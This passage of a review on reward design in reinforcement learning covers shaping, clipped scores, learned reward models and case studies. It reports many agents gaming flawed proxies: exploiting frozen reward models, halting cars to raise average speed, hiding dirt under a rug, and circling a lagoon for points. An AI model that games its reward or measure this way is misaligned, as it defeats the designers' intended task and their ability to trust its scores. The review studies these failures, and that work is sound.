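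An automatically built potential can also disrupt learning. *RECREG* (2026) found that, in a grid where agents had to obey a safety rule, one such potential made the paper's own algorithm settle on a suboptimal policy. With a variant of Q-learning, the same potential led to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward.

### Distance rewards and hindsight

The case against distance rewards predates most of these experiments. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift an object to a target. The arm received a reward of −1 at every step until the object was in place. Their method relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever the object ended up.

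Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced relabelling with a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to turn one string of bits into another. DQN alone solved it for strings of up to 13 bits, and DQN with relabelling solved it for up to 50. A reward based on the distance to the target string also solves this puzzle. On the robot tasks, however, relabelling worked better with the sparse reward than with distance-based ones. They took this as a sign that shaped rewards often don't fully match what the designer cares about, which here was whether the object reached the target. *ARCHER* (2018) modified the relabelling method and again found lower final performance with a distance-based reward, in two other simulated control tasks.

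Some of the 2017 distance rewards were differences of potentials without the discount factor, but they replaced the success reward instead of adding to it. The result is therefore not evidence against potential-based shaping, which keeps the task reward. Relabelling also gives the agent successes from the start, which removes much of the difficulty that a distance reward is meant to solve. Sparse rewards would compare less favourably if the agent had to find its first success by luck.

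### How the experimenters chose their tasks

Most of these tasks are small, and the experimenters often chose them because the bonus would cause problems in them. For their 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues looked for environments in which the novelty bonus demonstrably alters performance. Behboudian and colleagues wrote an adviser that pointed away from the goal, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar included a bonus that they had already proved an agent could exploit. These choices make it easier to see how an added term affects learning speed and the final policy when everything else stays the same.

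It also means that the results can't be used to estimate how often bonuses fail. All 20 runs failed, but they all used one bonus that was known to contain a loop. Estimating how likely a new bonus is to contain a loop would require a sample of the bonuses people write for their own tasks, including those that worked and were never written up.

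## Experiments that replace the reward

In the experiments below, agents learned from a replacement reward, R′, while the experimenters judged the results by the task reward, R. Most used games, because a program can record a game's score or winner without passing it to the agent.

### Clipped scores

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind trained DQN on many Atari games with a single set of training settings. This was difficult because the games score on different scales. A point in *Pong* is worth 1, while eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can bring 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger changes to the network, so settings that suit one game can ruin learning in another. DeepMind therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which made the ghost worth 1 as well.

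Most nonzero Atari rewards lie outside that range. An agent with clipped rewards therefore maximises how often it scores and ignores how much, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can change the optimal policy, using a bowling game with a single throw in which hitting one pin and hitting all ten both earn a clipped reward of 1. Suppose a safe throw always hits three pins, and a risky throw hits all ten 80% of the time and otherwise misses. The risky throw is better under the real score because it averages 8 pins. Under the clipped reward, it averages 0.8 and the safe throw earns 1, so the optimal policy chooses the safe throw and hits five fewer pins on average.

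Clipping rewards can change the policy even when nothing is random. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example from *Ms. Pac-Man*, where a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100. After clipping, two dots are worth more than a cherry.

Clipping nevertheless works well in Atari. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many of these games. In its experiments, clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the other ways of handling reward size. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clipping can make a task easier to learn, but good results also depend on the clipped reward being a good proxy for the score. In other tasks, clipping can lead to suboptimal policies.

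### Bringing back the full score

Removing the clipping alone is not enough. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained agents on 57 Atari games at once, and without clipping the baseline agents learned nothing on at least half of them. The values the network had to predict differed greatly in size between games. The running average of these values rose above 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never passed 15 in *Bowling*.

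Van Hasselt and colleagues had developed Pop-Art to address this problem. It keeps a running mean and spread of the values that the network should predict, and trains the network on those values after subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. Whenever the mean or spread changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. This lets the agent learn from the full score. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that replacing clipping with Pop-Art did not lower overall performance, but sometimes made agents behave quite differently.

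Pohlen and colleagues compressed the Q-values instead of the rewards. For positive values, they used

h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.01z

which turns 10 into about 2.4 and 1,600 into about 55. A ghost is still worth much more than a dot, but the numbers are small enough for stable learning. They proved that the optimal policy stays the same if actions have certain results. With uncertain results it can change, because the agent averages the compressed values. An even chance of 1,600 points or nothing is worth 800 points on average, but its compressed value is only 27.5. A certain 700 points has a compressed value of 32.5, so the agent would prefer it.

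The resulting agent beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games. It also learned from expert demonstrations and used a discount factor of 0.999 instead of the usual 0.99, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using the full score. DeepMind's later Agent57 also used compression, which became the dominant way of handling unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

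Changing the size of rewards can greatly affect an agent's performance, even when the ranking of policies stays the same. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) rescaled every reward in a simple game called Catch, with 12 runs per setting. A standard actor-critic agent scored 0.993 with the original rewards and 0.002 with rewards a thousand times larger. Adding Pop-Art normalisation raised the score with the larger rewards to 0.996. With rewards a thousand times smaller, the agent scored close to random play with or without Pop-Art, so the normalisation helped only when rewards were too large.

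### A reward learned from human choices

Clipping changes an existing score, but for many tasks nobody can write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people's choices instead. A person watches two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the one in which better things happen. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the model's output. The judging, reward-model training and agent training happen at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour.

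The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to S₁ for the first clip and S₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

and P₂ = 1 − P₁. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂]

summed over all the comparisons. If the person picks the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are ½. Suppose the first clip's total is higher by 2, so that P₁ is 0.88. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

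To keep the agent from learning the task in other ways, the researchers blacked out the score on the screen. They also hid the ends of episodes, because a robot whose episode ends when it falls over can learn from this to stay upright.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 700 human choices between pairs of clips for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. In other runs, a program made the choices and always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 choices nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results varied more.

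| Game | Compared with training on the game's own reward |
|---|---|
| *BeamRider*, *Pong* | Matched it or came close with 3,300 simulated choices |
| *Seaquest*, *Q\*bert* | Came close with simulated choices, but learned more slowly. With human choices, the agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert* |
| *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* | Improved substantially with simulated choices but never matched it |
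| *Enduro* | Did better with human choices |

In *Enduro*, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. People tended to choose clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing one, so the agent could learn from the reward model before it passed its first car. Human choices also worked better than simulated ones for a four-legged robot, because people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

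The *Enduro* result is weaker evidence against using the game score as the reward than it appears. Each test with human choices was a single run, and the agent trained on those choices beat one that had learned from clipped rewards. DQN reached comparable results on the same game, so a different algorithm could make up for the lack of human guidance.

The method went wrong in a test where all the simulated choices came from the start of training. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. Choices collected throughout training can correct such behaviour as it appears.

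Human choices are most useful for tasks that have no score. Christiano and colleagues used 900 choices, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The evidence is a video, because the task had no reward to measure success by. Developers later trained reward models for language models in much the same way.

### Agents that exploit a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when a reward model stops receiving new preference comparisons. They first trained agents on nine Atari games using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them simulated. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

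A new agent trained with the finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than the original agent, which had trained while the model was still learning. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* it did much worse. The reward model's output rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model mistakenly rated highly. When the comparisons continued throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score, since new comparisons corrected the model.

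Training on the learned reward usually led to lower scores than training on the game's own reward, even with continuing comparisons. The table gives average game scores for the same algorithm trained on each reward, with demonstrations in both cases.

| Game | Trained on the reward model | Trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 1,200 | 1,930 |
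| *Hero* | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Q\*bert* | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the game's reward had an advantage, because it received that reward at every step, whereas the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agent's experience. The gap in *Seaquest* has more specific causes. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent trained on comparisons never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to hiding the ends of episodes from the agent. They gave it a small penalty at the end of a game instead, but the extra time it gained to shoot enemies by staying underwater outweighed the penalty. The comparisons also did not convey how much the reward for collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface differs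 from the reward for shooting enemies. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100, so the reward model can learn the difference only from other comparisons that happen to include rewards in between.

Ibarz and colleagues also used human choices, which did worse than simulated ones in three games. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked deaths as bad, although the score doesn't penalise them, and the agent became passive. People's habit of rewarding apparent progress rather than the score had helped in *Enduro*. People also mislabelled 5 to 10% of the clips. In simulations, similar error rates did little harm in most games but a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

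### Learning from mistaken choices

Recent work has looked for a loss that tolerates such errors better. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose one called Soft-TAC:

loss = 1 − average of [y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns that the reward model predicts for the two clips, and y is 1 if the person chose the first and −1 if they chose the second. The number α sets how quickly the function tanh approaches its limits of −1 and 1.

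If the model rates one clip 10 points higher and the person picks the other by mistake, the cross-entropy loss is about 10. This loss keeps growing with the gap, so one wrong label can have a large influence on the model. The Soft-TAC loss for a single comparison is never more than 2. The 10% allowance in the 2017 method also limits the loss, to −log 0.05, or about 3, but the cross-entropy loss that Muslimani and colleagues describe as their baseline omits this allowance.

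For very large α, and with correct labels, the best reward models under Soft-TAC are provably exactly those that rank every compared pair as the person did. Random mistakes don't change the best model as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. In three simulated control tasks, agents trained on Soft-TAC reward models did as well as or better than agents trained on cross-entropy ones. In the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*, Soft-TAC captured different driving styles more distinctly.

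These guarantees apply only to the pairs that people compared. The frozen reward models in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments also fitted their comparisons well, but agents exploited them by behaving in ways the comparisons hadn't covered. Even with a better loss, people still need to compare new behaviour as it appears.

### Capture the Flag

Another way to find a training reward is to try many and keep those that lead to wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues did this for Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooter *Quake III Arena*, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

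In the capture-the-flag game that Jaderberg and colleagues studied, a match takes 4,500 actions. With their discount factor of 0.99, a win at the end is worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value at the start, so a reward for winning gives an agent almost no information about how to begin. They instead gave each agent its own internal reward, with a number for each of 13 game events other than winning, such as picking up a flag, capturing it, tagging an opponent or being tagged.

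Thirty agents trained together by playing matches against each other. Periodically, the program compared two agents by their estimated chance of winning. If one was clearly worse, it copied the other's policy, internal reward and training settings, and the program then raised or lowered some of the copied numbers by 20%. Selection therefore favoured internal rewards that led to wins, although no agent received a reward for winning. This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, with evolution as the search method.

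The designers still supplied some knowledge by deciding at the start which events were good and which were bad. A change of 20% can't turn a bonus into a penalty, so evolution only had to find their sizes. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing the flag doubled.

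Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of the agent to see what each part contributed. Some used *Quake*'s own points as a hand-written reward: 6 for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging an opponent who carries the flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. In one test, called fetch, two copies of an agent collected flags without opponents, a task these agents had not trained on.

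| Training | Reward | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Against itself | Win or loss only | Learned nothing in training |
| Against itself | *Quake*'s points | 9 |
| In a population | *Quake*'s points | 14 |
| In a population | Evolved | 23 |
| In a population, with memory on two timescales | Evolved | 37 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward, so evolving it raised the result from 14 flags to 23. Changing the agent's memory added even more. Fetch measures only how well two agents find and carry flags, so it doesn't show how large the effect on winning is. The evolved reward also changed during training, and the experiment doesn't show whether a new agent would benefit from the final numbers alone.

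The full agent played better than strong human players. In the tournament with people, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

### Proxies that are wrong on purpose

In Capture the Flag, the program kept checking the internal rewards against wins. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used no such check in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different ability on them, and measured the true reward only afterwards. They varied ability mainly by making the agent's neural network larger, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

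In one task, the agent controls some of the cars that merge onto a highway. The true reward penalises long commutes, while the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars a little, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose merging brings all ten cars to 20 metres per second. If one car stops and the other nine drive at 25, the average speed rises to 22.5, but the stopped car never arrives.

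The change from merging to stopping was abrupt, and a designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of it. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour, with a sharp fall in true reward, a phase transition. They found phase transitions for four of the nine proxies.

The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies. The drop was sudden for four of them and gradual for the fifth, in which an agent gave insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy rewarded the agent for lowering the patient's health risk, while the true reward also counted the financial cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting savings of $1,350 for each emergency visit avoided.

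Four of the proxies measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. The other five measured something different from the true reward or only part of what mattered, and four of them did harm. The fifth, in the Atari game *Riverraid*, rewarded an agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Better agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so the true score rose too.

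These counts depend on how one measures ability. Another *Riverraid* proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, counts as harmless because larger networks didn't lower the true reward. But training one agent for longer did lower it, after an initial improvement. Pan and colleagues also built the proxies themselves, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often designers' rewards fail.

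Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have caught most of the failures. Across 30 episodes of a given agent, the two usually had a strong positive correlation, even where more capable agents exploited the proxy. Only the highway speed proxy correlated negatively with the true reward. The correlation was higher early in training than at the end, when the agent had learned to raise the proxy without raising the true reward.

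Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small agent that people had judged acceptable. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five sets of policies, where guessing would score 50%.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Adding a potential-based term to a reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged, even when the reward is faulty. Osei (2026) built an example in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four with dirt and one with a bin. It can pick up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The true reward is the number of pieces delivered to the bin. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of squares with no visible dirt, up to 24.

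Tests of two hand-written policies confirmed that the sensor doesn't distinguish honest cleaning from hiding dirt. Over 20 random layouts, a policy that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered no pieces, while an honest policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces.

Osei then trained a DQN agent on changes in the sensor reading, plus a potential-based term that guided it towards dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. Covering dirt takes one action, while clearing more than one piece without covering it requires trips to the bin, so discounting favours using the rug. After 500 episodes, the agent reached a sensor reading of 23, covered two pieces and delivered none. The potential-based term helped the agent find dirt but gave it no lasting incentive to deliver the dirt to the bin.

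To fix this, Osei subtracted 2 from the reward whenever the agent covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. The new agent also reached 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

Osei also proved that in every episode

rise in the sensor reading = pieces delivered + cost

where the cost counts the pieces that the agent covered or was still carrying at the end. Capping the cost at K would therefore guarantee that deliveries are at least the rise in the reading minus K. The experiment used the penalty instead of a cap, so it didn't test this guarantee. Osei reports that the equation held exactly for both agents, but the figures for the first agent don't quite fit. The grid starts with 20 clean squares, so a reading of 23 is a rise of 3, and the check counts only 2.

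The penalty supplies enough information to calculate the true reward, even though the agent never received that reward directly. By the equation, anyone who can measure the cost can subtract it once from the rise in the reading and get exactly the number of deliveries. A designer who didn't know about the rug, or couldn't see the robot use it, couldn't write the penalty.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the level of the agent without a penalty. The penalty discouraged hiding dirt, but the agent apparently needed the demonstrations to keep delivering it. Osei also trained and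 tested both agents on a single layout.

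## Reports from single systems: Dota 2, a boat race and a bicycle

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that the AI company OpenAI had trained for ten months, beat the reigning world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in two consecutive games. The training reward had 21 hand-weighted terms, one of which was for winning. Training a system of that size dozens of times with different rewards is too expensive, so the evidence about this reward comes from one long run and a few smaller ones. The best-known failures of reward design also come from single systems. These reports lack the controls of a planned experiment, but they describe rewards that were meant to work, unlike the deliberately flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues designed.

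### Twenty-one rewards for one game

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by gaining experience and buying items with gold. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march between the bases along three lanes, and heroes earn gold by killing them. The game ends when one team destroys the other's central building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in that time.

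Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal as the highest possible chance of beating professional players. A reward for winning alone would express that goal, but it would give the agent one number for 20,000 decisions. They therefore added rewards for events that players generally consider good or bad. Team members who knew the game chose the weights at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. Some of the weights were:

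| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |

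The designers thought the gold and experience from killing an enemy already earned too much reward, so they added a penalty for the kill that cancels part of it. They also weighted health so that the last few points matter most. Losing the first half of a full health bar lowers a hero's reward by 0.56, and losing the second half lowers it by 1.44.

The program adjusts these rewards in three ways before the agent receives them. First, it subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes always add up to zero. When a team destroys a first-tier tower, each of its heroes gets 2.25 and each enemy hero gets −2.25, so saving a tower is worth as much as destroying one. The agent trains mostly against copies of itself, and without the subtraction, both teams could raise their rewards by killing creeps for hours and never attacking each other. According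 to *Dota Reward Function*, dfarhi's 2018 description of the reward, the developers subtracted the average to prevent this.

The program also shares rewards within a team. A setting called team spirit, τ, determines how much:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero gains 1,000 gold, which earns a reward of 6. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 4.56 and each teammate receives 0.36. With τ = 1, all five receive 1.2. The designers wanted heroes to act for the team, but sharing rewards makes it harder to learn whose action earned them. In short test runs, agents without sharing learned fastest at the very beginning, and agents with τ = 0.5 did best soon afterwards. OpenAI Five started training with τ = 0.3 and finished with τ = 1.

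Finally, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10 min)

where T is the time since the game began. Heroes become so much more powerful during a game that most of the reward would otherwise come from its last part, and the agent would neglect the opening. A first-tier tower is worth 2.25 at the start, 0.81 after 20 minutes and 0.23 after 45. A win is worth 5 at any time.

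### Almost a potential

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, "though the guarantees therein do not apply here". The resemblance is clearest in dfarhi's description. Each hero has a score that depends on factors such as its health and its team's buildings, and the reward is the increase in this score from one moment to the next. If a hero loses health and recovers it, the loss and the gain roughly cancel. This remains true when the enemy's average is subtracted, because the difference between two potentials is itself a potential.

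Other parts of the reward do break the form. The reward is the plain change in score, without the discount factor γ that the theorem requires. In the smaller test runs, the agent had a planning horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% of its full value. If a hero gains health worth 2 points and loses it again three minutes later, the loss counts for only 0.74 at the time of the gain. The time factor reduces this further, to 0.63. Under the potential-based formula, the discounted rewards from the gain through the loss would add up to zero.

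The reward for gold departs further from the potential-based form. The agent receives 0.006 for every unit of gold it gains and loses no reward when it loses or spends gold. A hero that gains 500 gold, loses it and gains it again has earned 6 points but owns only 500 gold. Subtracting reward at the same rate would be impractical, because a hero that bought an item for 1,000 gold would lose 6 points, more than the bonus for winning. A true potential could have avoided this by also counting the value of the hero's items.

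A designer could also define the potential as all the gold a hero has ever gained, which never goes down. The gold reward would then be a change in potential. But Grześ showed that the guarantee also requires the potential to be 0 when the game ends, so the program would have to subtract the whole amount on the last step, which OpenAI's program did not do.

This reward could lead an agent to give up some chance of winning in exchange for gold. Suppose a game is about to end after 20 minutes. Winning gives each hero 5, plus 5 × 0.36 for destroying the ancient, or 6.8, and losing gives −6.8. Ten percentage points of winning chance are therefore worth 1.36. Another 630 gold for every hero on the team is worth the same, so an agent that had to choose between them would have no reason to prefer the better chance of winning. In most games this choice rarely arises, because gold buys items that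 help a team win.

The team did find one sign that the agent could win more often without earning more shaped reward. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same as before, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

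The designers also noticed all five heroes gathering in one lane and fighting whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers then assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane. They later compared training with and without this rule and found that it made little difference. Without that comparison, they could have wrongly concluded that the penalty fixed the problem.

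### Rewarding only the win

OpenAI twice trained a *Dota 2* agent on wins and losses alone, first in a one-on-one version of the game. Its main agent for that version, which beat several leading professionals in August 2017, also received rewards for basic measures such as health and last hits, the blows that kill a creep and earn its gold (OpenAI, *More on Dota 2*, 2017). The agent trained without these extra rewards learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while midway (OpenAI, 2018). It reached 70 on the TrueSkill rating scale, about the level of a semi-professional player, compared with 90 for the best one-on-one agent.

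That is a good score for an agent that learned only from results. The 20-point gap is harder to interpret because the score of 90 belongs to the project's best agent, which may have differed in more than its reward.

The five-player test gave a similar result. An agent rewarded only for winning reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play is 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. OpenAI's hand-written program, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, had about 105, and the version of OpenAI's agent that beat the world champions had 254. These ratings aren't comparable with those from the one-on-one game, where 70 meant a semi-professional. Berner and colleagues were surprised that the agent rewarded only for winning got so far, although it needed many more games than one with the shaped reward. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate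 fights near the end of the game, when the reward was closest.

The two agents in this test also differed in their planning horizon, which was 180 seconds with the shaped reward and an hour without it. The designers had good reason to lengthen it, because with a 180-second horizon a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of its value, and the agent would have had almost nothing to learn from at the start of a game. With an hour-long horizon, the same win counts for about 47% of its value. But a longer horizon also brings more chance events into every estimate, which may slow early learning. The comparison doesn't include a run with the shaped reward and the hour-long horizon, which would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the horizon.

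Both tests suggest that the extra rewards greatly reduced the training needed, but neither shows how good a win-only agent could become, because OpenAI Five trained for ten months and no win-only agent was given comparable training. OpenAI also used the shaped reward to train a second agent from scratch for two months with the final set-up, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the first agent's success. It doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because both runs also used hand-written scripts, which bought the heroes' items and chose which abilities to improve, and an enormous amount of computation.

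OpenAI's agents learned one skill, creep blocking, both with and without a special reward. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting starts closer to its own tower. OpenAI trained the one-on-one agent in this skill separately, with its own reward, because creep blocking takes place before the opponent appears. An improved version of the skill raised the agent's rating by one point. Later, a team member left an agent for a two-against-two game training over a holiday and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without any reward for it. The special reward was therefore unnecessary for learning the skill, at least with enough training. How much time the reward saved is unknown, because the two agents played different versions of the game and the discovery was an accident.

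### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI had already published a much less successful case in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives no points for moving along the course. Players score by hitting targets placed along the route, and OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

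The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, nobody could score as much by completing the course normally.

This is a case of reward replacement, because the task was to finish the race but the agent was trained on a proxy, the score. Circling scored higher than any race the agent could have finished, so a stronger learner would have been even less likely to leave the lagoon. Adding a potential-based term for progress along the course wouldn't have helped, because it would have left the same policies optimal. A bonus for finishing could have changed which policies were optimal, but only if it was worth more than the points the agent could collect in the lagoon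 in the remaining time.

Whether the agent failed depends on what counts as the task reward. The Atari experiments with clipped and learned rewards used the game score as the final measure of success, and by that standard the boat did well. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games. A table of scores would have ranked the agent above most human players, and the researchers recognised the problem because they watched it drive.

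OpenAI suggested three remedies but did not report testing any of them. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. People could judge its behaviour during training, and perhaps a few judgements would have been enough to stop the circling. Or a program could infer what racing games usually reward from many similar games. OpenAI warned that if most games give only a small penalty for driving off the road, the program might infer that the penalty should also be small in a setting where doing so is dangerous. Ibarz and colleagues later combined demonstrations and human judgements in Atari games, with mixed results.

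### Bonuses an agent can collect again

In an older case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) added a reward to help a simulated bicycle keep its balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, according to a passage Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

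A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres gets up to 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and loses the same distance during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for distance lost, 25 laps earn about as much as riding 1,000 metres straight towards the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known faults of this kind to rewards that are not potential-based. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments, which used the same kind of bonus as the bicycle task, support this diagnosis. The repair is to base the shaping reward on a potential that depends on the distance to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm report that, after an early stage in which the bicycle rode in circles, they solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

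A soccer robot is often mentioned alongside the bicycle. According to Forbes and colleagues, who take the story from Ng, Harada and Russell, the robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Touching the ball is useful in soccer because of what it usually leads to, but the robot received the same reward for every touch, however little it achieved. Forbes and colleagues don't mention whether the robot also received a reward for goals, so it is unclear whether the touch reward was added to a goal reward or replaced it. They also don't suggest a fix. One possible fix would be to reward the robot for gaining possession and subtract the same amount for losing it, so that vibrating would earn nothing over time.

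A more recent fix follows this principle, though not completely. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent for an Atari game in which a kangaroo climbs from platform to platform to reach her joey. To realign the agent's behaviour with that aim, the experimenters rewarded progress along the route. On each platform, the agent gains a point for every pixel it moves in the right direction and loses a point for every pixel it moves back. It also gains a fifth of a point for every pixel it moves up and loses the same amount for every pixel it moves down. The agent therefore earns no net reward for walking back and forth or jumping on the spot, unlike the bicycle agent when it rode in circles.

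The code for this reward, printed in the paper, penalizes backward movement except after a crash, when the reward is 0 whatever the change in position. If the crash sends the player back to the bottom, the agent keeps the reward for its first climb and can earn it again on the next. The number of lives in the game limits how often this can happen, so the flaw is small compared with the one in the bicycle's reward.

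*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem in a robot bicycle by not rewarding progress. The driving robot receives the most reward when its forward speed and rate of turning match the commanded values, with weights of 3 and 1.5. Riding in circles therefore lowers the reward if the command is to go straight. The robot also receives a constant 2 for continuing to drive, and there are further terms for an upright body, an upright head and wheels that touch the ground. So many hand-weighted terms make it hard to tell the task reward from the shaping. Keeping the head upright could be part of the task or only a means to it, and whether the term is potential-based matters only if it is a means.

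### Weights that favour doing nothing

A reward can measure the right thing and still lead to the wrong behaviour if its values are badly chosen. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a contest, describes such a case. Contestants trained a simulated skeleton to move at a requested velocity, but the original reward's penalty for not moving was so small that one team's agents stood still.

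The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, while moving at the correct velocity still earned 10. Suppose the original penalty for standing still was 1.5. An agent that did nothing would have received 8.5 of a possible 10 at every step, and trying to walk would have risked a fall to gain at most 1.5 more. After the change, the penalty reaches its cap and standing still earns −2. Both versions give the most reward to an agent that walks correctly, but the change raised the most a beginner could gain per step by trying to walk from 1.5 to 12.

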